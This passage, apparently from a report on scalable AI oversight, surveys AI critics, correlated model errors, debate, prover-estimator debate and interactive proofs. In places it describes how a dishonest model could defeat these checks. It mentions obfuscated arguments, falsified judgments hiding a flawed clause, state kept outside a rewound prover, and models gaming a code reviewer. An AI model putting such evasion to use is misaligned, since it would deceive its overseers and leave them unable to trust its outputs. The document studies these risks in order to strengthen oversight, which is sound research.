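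Critics mainly help people recognise errors in existing outputs. The experiments below all test this, so they do not show whether a person working with a critic could anticipate errors.

### Early experiments on summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise passages and to criticise the summaries. They asked paid labellers to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could, with no time limit. Some labellers also saw eight criticisms from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. These labellers found about 50% more flaws than the others and took only slightly longer. On summaries written by the model, labellers found something to criticise in 54% without help and 78% with it.

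People who see a long list of objections may accept bad ones, so the team also tested the critic on flaws it knew were real. Some labellers wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw in each. Other labellers found 27% of these flaws unaided and 45% with the critic. By the formula above, *ca* was about 0.25, so the critic led them to a quarter of the flaws they would otherwise have missed, though they still missed more than half of the total. The labellers who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unaided ones, so the extra criticisms were not noticeably worse.

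Saunders and colleagues also studied whether a model can explain the flaws it can detect. They had a model write two summaries and used two methods to choose the better one. One method used the model's estimate of the probability that each summary was flawed. The other had the model write a criticism of each summary, which people rated for severity. If the model could explain every flaw it detected, choosing by criticisms should have worked about as well as choosing by probabilities. For summaries it worked less well, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Choosing by criticisms also worked less well on a logic puzzle, but it worked better on addition and reading comprehension.

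Part of this gap may have a harmless explanation. The team suggests that a model could recognise a labeller's writing style and know that their summaries are often flawed, without knowing of any particular flaw. Even so, an overseer who relies on written objections gets no benefit from what the model detects but does not write down.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They were supposed to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it.

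The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. The human reviewers wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely outperform the models, but these reviewers were typical of the people OpenAI employed to train ChatGPT.

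Both models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, the team had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques of each program and gave each candidate the score

predicted human rating + weight × number of quoted passages

The reviewer received the highest-scoring critique. A higher weight selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. The team did not know which weight was best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each weight.

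Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft deleted many of its comments. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones. In this experiment, CriticGPT found most of the bugs that were caught, and the humans mainly made the objections more accurate.

McAleese and colleagues also tested how far a person's judgment that an answer is flawless can be trusted. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a human rater had called flawless. Where CriticGPT raised a problem, another person reviewed the example with the critique, and in 24% of cases judged that it had found a serious problem. Second raters who worked without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the examples that the first rater had called flawless.

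These two figures aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only examples that the critic had flagged. If the critic had flagged a third of the examples, for instance, the assisted reviewers would have confirmed serious problems in 8% of the whole set, which is close to 6%. The critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers to be too harsh. Still, reviewers rejected many of the "flawless" ratings when they checked them again, with or without a critic's help.

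### Critics in routine use

OpenAI has since made AI code review routine. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems now write more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviewed every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer worked much better when it could read the whole codebase than when it saw only the changed lines, so a critic's access matters as well as its ability. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

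A third-party summary, ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), adds that OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs, and that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. These figures measure whether the comments were useful. They don't count the bugs the reviewer failed to mention, so they don't give a detection rate.

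Planting errors lets researchers measure what share of them a checker finds. The GPT-5 checker that Bianchi and colleagues tested on scientific papers, described in the previous section, found 60% of the mistakes they had inserted. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported detection rates of about 99% in an easier setting. Five AI models approved or rejected restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and a customer review supplied to the models always revealed the problem.

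The models had difficulty with the correct recommendations. They wrongly rejected 39% of them when no explanation was given, and 60% when the recommendation came with a detailed account of how an assistant had supposedly checked each requirement. As the accounts became more elaborate, the false alarm rate of one open model, Qwen3-Next, rose from 58% to 96%, while those of two Anthropic models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen3-Next was also about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so an overseer could not use its confidence to filter out the false alarms.

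About 60% of the false alarms occurred because the model couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated this cause and cut Qwen3-Next's highest false alarm rates by about a third. Some models still rejected correct recommendations more often when the accounts were longer, often because no review confirmed that the restaurant met a requirement.

False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose 1 output in 20 contains an error, and a critic catches 99% of errors but also flags 39% of correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, the human has to judge about 420 flagged ones, of which about 50 contain errors. If the critic instead flagged 60% of correct outputs, only about 1 flag in 12 would be right. Someone who has to reject eleven objections for every one they accept may become careless and reject valid ones too, which would reduce *a* and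 therefore the detection rate.

### What a critic's silence is worth

How much an overseer can conclude from a critic's lack of objections depends on how readily the critic objects. Suppose that 5% of outputs contain an error. A cautious critic flags 60% of the errors and 5% of the correct outputs. If it does not flag an output, the chance that the output contains an error falls from 5% to about 2.2%. A more suspicious critic flags 95% of the errors and 60% of the correct outputs. If this critic does not flag an output, the chance falls to about 0.7%.

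Silence from a critic that readily flags possible errors is stronger evidence that an output is correct than silence from a more cautious critic, but the human has to deal with far more objections. Tuning a critic to avoid false alarms, as OpenAI reportedly did, makes its objections more trustworthy but weakens its silence as evidence. An overseer who wants to cite a critic's silence needs to know how the critic was tuned.

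The overseer also needs to know whether the critic misses the same errors as other checkers. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% get past both, and the second checker adds nothing.

Researchers measure this overlap by comparing how often two checkers agree with how often they would agree by chance. One such measure, error consistency, is

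*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than independent checkers would, and 1 means they always agree. Two independent checkers that each miss 20% of errors would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. The values in the table are calculated from the formula.

| Overlap *κ* | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
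|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The last column matters most for a human who has found no errors. It corresponds to *c*, the critic's detection rate for errors that the human missed, which can be much lower than its detection rate for errors in general.

In the earlier example, 200 clean checks by a human who notices 10% of errors raised the probability that the predictor is reliable from 50% to 73%. Suppose a critic checks the same items and also finds no errors, and the human would have accepted any valid objection. The probability rises to over 99% if the critic would catch 60% of the errors the human missed, but only to about 76% if it would catch 2% of them. A test on ordinary planted errors might not distinguish these cases, because the critic might catch 60% of the planted errors in both.

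### Errors that models share

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much AI models' errors overlap. Their version of *κ* counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two collections of multiple-choice questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is not simply because good models agree on the right answers, since the measure corrects for accuracy.

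The same team had models judge whether other models' written answers were right, without showing them the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had been right more often on the multiple-choice version (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model). If each model was right as often in its written answers as on the multiple-choice version, the judge must have accepted at least half of the smaller Qwen model's wrong answers and at least a third of the Llama model's.

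Goel and colleagues worry that people will rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes get harder to find, just as those mistakes are becoming more alike. Their evidence for the growing similarity is a correlation among models available by early 2025, and their measure of similarity covers only multiple-choice questions. Critics that write detailed objections may share fewer mistakes, or more. Until someone measures this, an overseer should not assume that critics from two companies make independent mistakes.

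There is also evidence that using a model from a different family helps. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question, then measured how improbable the answer's words were according to a second model. They treated a surprising answer as a likely error. They scored the method by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer was more surprising than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

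On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the method scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's uncertainty about its own answer. A much stronger critic was no better than one only slightly stronger. The best results came from pairs of similar-sized models from different families. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, the score was 0.90, compared with 0.84 when it checked a much smaller Qwen model. This suggests a critic with different training can be as useful as a more powerful one, at least for some kinds of error.

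Although the two models are similar in size, Qwen-7B was about 15 percentage points more accurate than OLMo-7B on the same questions. Gorbett and Jana never tested a checker that was weaker than the model it checked. On TriviaQA, where models have to produce facts without a list of options, stronger checkers did better. One pair with almost equal accuracy scored 0.42, worse than guessing. The method fails when both models lack the same knowledge, because the checker then assigns the wrong answer a high probability.

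Gorbett and Jana also asked the checkers directly whether each answer was correct. On MMLU this scored 0.52, compared with 0.75 for the surprise measure on the same pairs. The models' probabilities contained information missing from their explicit verdicts, much as Saunders and colleagues had found with summaries. These were general-purpose models, and training them as critics might narrow the gap. But an ordinary model's verdict of "no error" can be much weaker evidence than its internal probabilities.

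### How people respond to help

Even a good critic is of little use if people do not act on its objections. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that an AI system was usually right. People who expect a correct answer may show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe, and give too little weight to signs that the answer is wrong.

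In one experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done about as well by accepting every one.

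Subject experts had confirmed that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, its list included at least one point likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, though often fewer than half of the points were useful in this way. The freelancers therefore had relevant help, but it did not improve their answers, which suggests a low *a* in the formula. People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

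An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave slightly more encouraging results. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot that had answered three of them correctly when asked directly. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the chatbot's 75%. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the chatbot had got wrong. The next section covers debate, which develops this idea by having two models argue for opposing answers.

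An influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that the participants probably benefited from knowledge the chatbot lacked. They could answer the questions they knew and accept the chatbot's answer on the rest. This advantage shrinks as models gain more of that knowledge, and it doesn't require anyone to find an error in the model's reasoning.

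Several people who use the same critic may also start to miss the same errors. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used one AI-written critique to rate a research paper and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper and four people, the narrower spread could be chance. But the points a critique includes can influence what its readers notice. If it leaves out a flaw, all four may overlook it, and their four approvals would then be little stronger as evidence than one.

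### Whether to adopt the standard

The main reason to judge predictors against a human with AI help is that the help is easy to supply and keeps improving. A critic model can review every change to a company's code, which is impractical for people who need 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues estimated that training a model as a critic reduced the number of inserted bugs it missed by about as much as using 30 times more computing power in its initial training. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though people found those summaries harder to fault. An unaided human is a fixed standard that predictors will increasingly surpass, and using it ignores tools that real overseers already have.

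A disadvantage of this standard is that it changes with every new critic. A predictor that is efficient relative to a person using CriticGPT may not be efficient relative to the same person using a model from 2026. Developers can partly address this by specifying the critic's version, instructions and access, how readily it flags errors, and how much time the human has. They can also keep old outputs and check them again with each new critic. If a new critic reveals errors in outputs that previously passed, the earlier clean record was at least partly due to the overseer's limitations. For example, the number of known errors in FrontierMath jumped after a review that used AI.

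This works less well if the predictor and the critic change together. At OpenAI, according to Trębacz, the same Codex model both writes and reviews code. A shared model lets the critic know whatever the writer knows, which is partly why Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to summarise and criticise. But the critic also has the same gaps in its knowledge, and it might share any reason the writer had to hide a flaw. An overseer can reduce this risk by adding a critic from another model family and measuring how many of the first critic's misses it catches.

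A more serious objection is that critics trained on human approval may miss the same errors that people miss. CriticGPT's training rewarded critiques that people rated highly. McAleese and colleagues recognised that raters may struggle to verify obscure claims or notice when a critique omits an important problem. Rewarding these raters' approval could teach a critic to focus on flaws that people already find convincing and to drop valid objections that they cannot follow. The critic would then help mainly with errors that people can confirm.

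Inserting bugs was partly a response to this problem. A rater who knows where the bug is can reward a critique for catching it, even if they would never have found it themselves. Critics trained without the altered code did much worse. But somebody had to think of each inserted bug, and natural errors may be different. Developers could also train code critics on results that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program crashes, but such results are rarely available for a predictor of human judgements.

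None of these measures helps when an objection is correct but the human cannot check it. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one. An overseer who sees only the critique has to trust it or ignore it. McAleese and colleagues suggest that a single critique may be much weaker than a longer exchange in which models explain the problem to the overseer. For example, the SmartVault's owner could ask a second model to dispute the claim about the light in the diamond, then follow the argument until it reaches a point that someone with no knowledge of optics can check.

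## Debate and interactive proofs as the standard of comparison

An overseer who cannot check a critic's objection can ask a second model to answer it and then let the critic reply. *Debate* turns this exchange into a game in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and the one that convinces the judge wins. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models by having them play this game against themselves. If debate is the standard of comparison, a predictor counts as efficient when no opponent of similar ability can persuade the judge that it is wrong.

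Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show the strongest reply, and the two copies can play on until the game ends, when the novice only has to count the score.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can reduce a claim that takes long to check to one that is quick to check. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add small numbers and test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test all sixteen. In each round, Alice splits her claim in half, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he disputes.

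| Round | Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the false count somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves must add up to the number she is defending, so if that number is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong. If she had claimed six primes and given the true count for every range, Bob would have had nothing to dispute. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the first million numbers takes about 20 rounds and still ends with the judge testing one number.

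Most debates would take place in ordinary language. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge may already feel sure. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it thinks would change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels confident sooner. A judge who stopped after hearing "Bali" would never have thought about the passport.

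### What a weak judge can decide

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to estimate how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Alone, this judge can answer only questions it can solve quickly. If a single model proposes answers, the judge can also handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check, as with a crossword.

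An opponent extends the judge's reach further. Suppose that Alice makes a statement *x* about a question *q*, Bob replies with *y*, and the judge *H* says yes or no. Alice can be sure of winning if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include finding the best move in a game with a limited number of turns and simulating a physical system for exponentially many steps. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and do not expect real models to reach this limit.

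The judge also needs to read very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a method called cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob names one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks only that step. If the computation has *s* elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input.

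Alice's record may still be as long as the computation itself, and Bob has to search it for the false step. The judge's verdict therefore depends on how well Bob searches.

### What an unrefuted answer shows

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, they hope that each debater's best strategy will be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) say in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which argues for the truth. They doubt that these conditions are realistic.

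Where the conditions hold, debate does much to distinguish a reliable predictor from one whose errors the overseer cannot find. An overseer who searches alone and finds no errors may just be bad at finding them. In a debate, an opponent as able as the first model searches for errors, and the judge only has to recognise the ones it points out. If the opponent cannot refute an answer, that is therefore evidence that the answer is correct, and not only evidence about the judge's ability.

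The strength of this evidence depends on *p*, the probability that a debate exposes a false answer. Suppose that the answer has a 50% chance of being true before the debate and that the judge never rejects a true one. If the answer survives the debate, the probability that it is true becomes 1/(2 − *p*), which is 100% if *p* = 1, 91% if *p* = 0.9, 67% if *p* = 0.5 and still 50% if *p* = 0.

A strong opponent does not guarantee a high *p*, because the debaters may lack access to the facts. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. The same is true of any fact neither debater can access, such as the contents of the tenth barrel. A debater's victory shows only that it did better than its opponent, as in a comparison of two forecasters.

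### Flaws that neither debater can locate

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more serious difficulty, the *obfuscated arguments* problem. A dishonest debater can make an argument that both sides know is flawed, though neither can find the flaw.

Testing whether a number is prime is an example. Fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a very large number on an ordinary computer. Suppose *N* is the product of two huge primes, but Alice claims that *N* is prime. She argues that no number from 2 to the square root of *N* divides it. She splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor.

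Bob knows from a fast test that *N* is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. But he cannot tell which half contains the divisor without learning something about the divisor. If he guesses, he has a 50% chance of picking the false claim in each round. His chance of guessing right in 20 rounds out of 20 is about one in a million, and the 2,048-bit numbers common in encryption would need about 1,000 rounds. Once he picks a half with no divisor, all of Alice's remaining claims are true, and she wins.

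Alice does not need to know where the flaw is either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes the general form of the problem. Alice splits a question into several parts and answers just one of them wrongly, in such a way that neither debater could feasibly work out which. With prime numbers, Bob could still win if the rules let him show the judge the fast test, but he may have no such shortcut for other questions.

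Bob can anticipate that Alice's argument contains an error, but he cannot recognise the error in any step. Giving him the same ability as Alice doesn't help, because she can build the flawed argument much more easily than he can find the flaw. For arguments like this, *p* may be close to zero. An answer that survives the debate may be true, or it may be false with a flaw that is too hard to find. The judge still has to decide whether Alice is reliable or Bob merely cannot find her errors.

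### Debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE theorem avoids obfuscated arguments by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob could find the factors of *N*. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops this assumption. It considers tasks that people can write out as a computation in which some steps require a human's judgement. For example, reviewing a long legal contract might require a lawyer's judgement on each clause. The debaters must finish in polynomial time, while the judge does far less work and consults the human only a few times.

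When such a protocol exists for a task, the debater on the correct side has a computationally feasible strategy that wins more often than it loses. The main condition is that this debater can carry out the whole computation. Bob can then compare Alice's record with his own and point to the first step where they differ. He could do this for the primes up to 16, but not for the divisors of a huge *N*, because trying every possible divisor would take far too long. Doubly-efficient debate therefore lets an honest debater win without unlimited computing power, but it does not help with arguments too long for either side to check.

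Prover-estimator debate is designed for those arguments, so Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks an estimate that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

Suppose Alice splits the possible divisors of *N* into 100 ranges and says that none of them contains a divisor. One range does, but Bob cannot tell which, so he gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. His estimates imply that about one of the 100 claims is false, so they do not support Alice's conclusion. She must now show that one of his estimates is badly wrong, but she does not know where the divisor is either. If she picks a range at random and says it certainly contains no divisor, she will probably be right, but Bob's estimate for that range was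 only one percentage point off. His estimates only have to be indistinguishable from the truth for an opponent with Alice's computing power, as with the survival predictions that no efficient observer could fault.

The guarantee depends on a stability condition, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not change the overall answer. Suppose an honest Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being correct and treats the steps as independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and Alice may lose despite being right. An argument that draws on 100 independent sources and needs only most of them to be correct would easily survive the same estimates. A judge using this protocol can therefore put some trust in a winning answer, but should not conclude that an answer is false just because a long and fragile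 argument for it lost.

### Proofs that need no truthful party

All of these protocols rely on one debater arguing for the truth. But overseers need help most when they do not know whether they can trust any model, and two copies of one model might share a reason to mislead the judge. An *interactive proof* avoids this problem by using only one powerful but untrusted party, the *prover*. A weaker *verifier* questions the prover, then accepts or rejects its claim. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and any dishonest prover must have only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

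In 1992, Adi Shamir completed a proof that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate can decide with two debaters. But Shamir's method needs a full mathematical description of the computation, so it does not work if some steps consult an *oracle*, a black box such as a human or a database that answers questions without revealing how. Debate still works with oracles, which is a large part of its appeal for AI oversight.

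Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. For example, suppose a computation collects 10,000 human verdicts and reports whether the number of approvals is even. One false verdict reverses the result, so a verifier that doesn't know where to look has to check almost all of them. In a debate, an honest opponent would point to the false verdict.

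Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem to *robust* computations. A computation is *ε*-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols has three main steps:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it cannot change the list later.
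2. The prover demonstrates, with a standard cryptographic method, that the computation produces the claimed output if the listed answers are right.
3. The verifier picks about 2/*ε* entries at random, puts the same questions to the oracle, and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If the claimed output is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction *ε* of the listed answers are false. The probability that the verifier's 2/*ε* checks miss all of them is at most (1 − *ε*)^(2/*ε*), which is below 14%. If the computation can tolerate 5% wrong answers, 40 checks miss them with a probability of about 13%, and 270 checks reduce this to about one in a million. The number of checks, *O*(1/*ε*), is the same whether the computation asks a thousand questions or a billion.

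This is the formula for the probability of finding no errors, (1 − *ed*)^*n*, with an error rate of *ε* and a detection rate of 1. Earlier, finding no errors only put an upper limit on a predictor's error rate, but here a limit is enough to settle the answer, because an error rate below *ε* cannot change the output.

The detection rate is 1 only because the protocol treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition. This makes sense if the oracle is a human and the target is what that human would say. If the target is whether the SmartVault's diamond is safe, a human watching the doctored footage will confirm the prover's false answers, and the verifier will accept the proof.

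Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers. People make mistakes, so a result that depended on every answer would not mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional slips, but it may not stop a dishonest prover. Suppose five people judge each of a contract's 10,000 clauses, and the contract is acceptable only if every clause is. A prover could hide one disastrous clause by falsifying three of the five judgments on it, out of 50,000 in total. The verifier would need tens of thousands of checks to have a good chance of finding one of the false answers. Chen and colleagues leave open which tasks redundancy can make robust.

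Another protocol handles computations that are not robust, provided that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so the verifier can almost always catch a lie by comparing the prover's polynomial with the oracle at a single random point. Any database can be converted into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement follows such a polynomial.

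### Rewinding the prover

When the prover is an AI model, the verifier may be able to save its state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability in place of the cryptographic fingerprint. The prover first works out its full list of answers, along with a record of the computation. The verifier then saves the prover's state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another.

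A dishonest prover that remembered the earlier questions could make up each new answer to fit the ones it had already given. Rewinding erases that memory, so the prover's reply to every possible question depends only on the saved state. It therefore cannot do better than a prover that wrote down all its answers in advance. The verifier then checks a random sample of the answers with the oracle, as Chen and colleagues do, which again takes *O*(1/*ε*) oracle questions.

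Rewinding makes the protocol more efficient and removes its dependence on cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues mention recent results by AI systems, still under review, that would weaken some of the assumptions behind modern cryptography. These results would not affect their protocol's guarantee, which holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

They tested it with an image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and is right 59.4% of the time when the pixels are chosen at random. Each computation ran the classifier on many different sets of six pixels from one image and output whether it guessed, say, a 7 for most of them. It used between 256 and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) sets. The verifier queried the classifier a median of about 76 times (between 74 and 80, depending on the size of the computation). The chance of accepting a false result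 was at most about one in a trillion.

The number of consultations hardly changed with size because the median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. With *ε* = 0.31, the probability that 77 random checks all miss is 0.69⁷⁷, or about one in 2.5 trillion. A computation that tolerated only 1% wrong answers would need about 2,800 checks for the same certainty.

The experiment shows how little work the checks can take, but not that the verifier needed the prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could estimate a simple majority without help by sampling about the same number of pixel sets. They also chose 50 images for which the computation was fairly robust. For the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as running them directly. That comparison used answers prepared in advance, and the difference would be much smaller with a slow oracle.

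The guarantee fails if a dishonest prover can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. A developer who runs a chatbot on its own servers can probably prevent this. Preventing it is much harder with an agent that can write files, send messages or leave notes on a website, because the verifier would have to rewind those too. The saved state must also include the source of the model's random choices. Somebody who only uses a model over the internet usually cannot rewind it, so the method requires more access than most outside overseers have.

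### Verifiers who make mistakes

People sometimes misjudge even a simple check. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse a human who questions a single model, accepts its claim after enough checks pass, and rejects it as soon as one fails. Their analysis requires known limits on how often a check will pass a false claim, whatever the model says, and on how often the human will carry out a check incorrectly.

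Suppose each check has a 10% chance of exposing a false claim. The human needs 29 checks to bring the probability of accepting a false claim below 5%, since 0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%. But if the human wrongly fails 1% of sound steps, a true claim passes all 29 checks only 75% of the time. With more checks, the human accepts fewer false claims but also rejects more true ones. A tired human will make more mistakes on the later checks, which worsens this tradeoff.

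Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a conference timetable and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser can pick one requirement at random and check it against the speaker and room records. If the timetable breaks only one of its 1,000 requirements, a random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the conflict. The organiser would need about 3,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, so checking every requirement once would be quicker. Random checks save effort only if a false claim must contain many errors or if each check tests many parts of the claim at once.

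When a predictor multiplies two matrices, or tables of numbers, a human can test the whole answer at once. If the predictor claims that AB = C, the human multiplies both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and sees whether the results match. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five tests at most about 3% of the time. For two 100 × 100 matrices, five tests take about 150,000 multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes a million. For judgements about law or ethics, nobody has a comparable test with a known chance of exposing a mistake.

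### Experiments with judges

In the first experiment on debate, Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Some of this improvement may be due to the experiment's design. According to Guan and colleagues, the judge picked the more likely of the two digits that the debaters had named, which is easier than choosing among ten. The debaters also could not lie about a pixel, whereas a debater in an ordinary argument can misquote a source.

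Later experiments used questions in ordinary language. Teams led by Julian Michael (2023), Akbir Khan (2024) and Zachary Kenton (2024) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, when the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, human and AI judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters. In Michael's study, many of the human judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

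These results support debate over a consultant that has a 50% chance of defending a falsehood. That is a weak baseline, because most models that people consult are right more often. The experimenters also guaranteed that one debater would argue for the correct answer. The studies therefore tested whether judges benefit from having a truthful debater, but not whether an overseer will have one.

Other experiments have been less encouraging about splitting arguments into parts. In a 2020 study, William Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable. The protocols above depend on a judge who can reliably check the last step, and this study suggests that people often cannot do so without seeing the rest of the argument.

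In the chatbot experiment by Recchia and colleagues and in the false-trust experiment, seeing arguments for both sides seemed to partly protect people from an AI's wrong answers. Neither experiment had two models respond to each other, so both studies tested two-sided information, which is only part of a debate.

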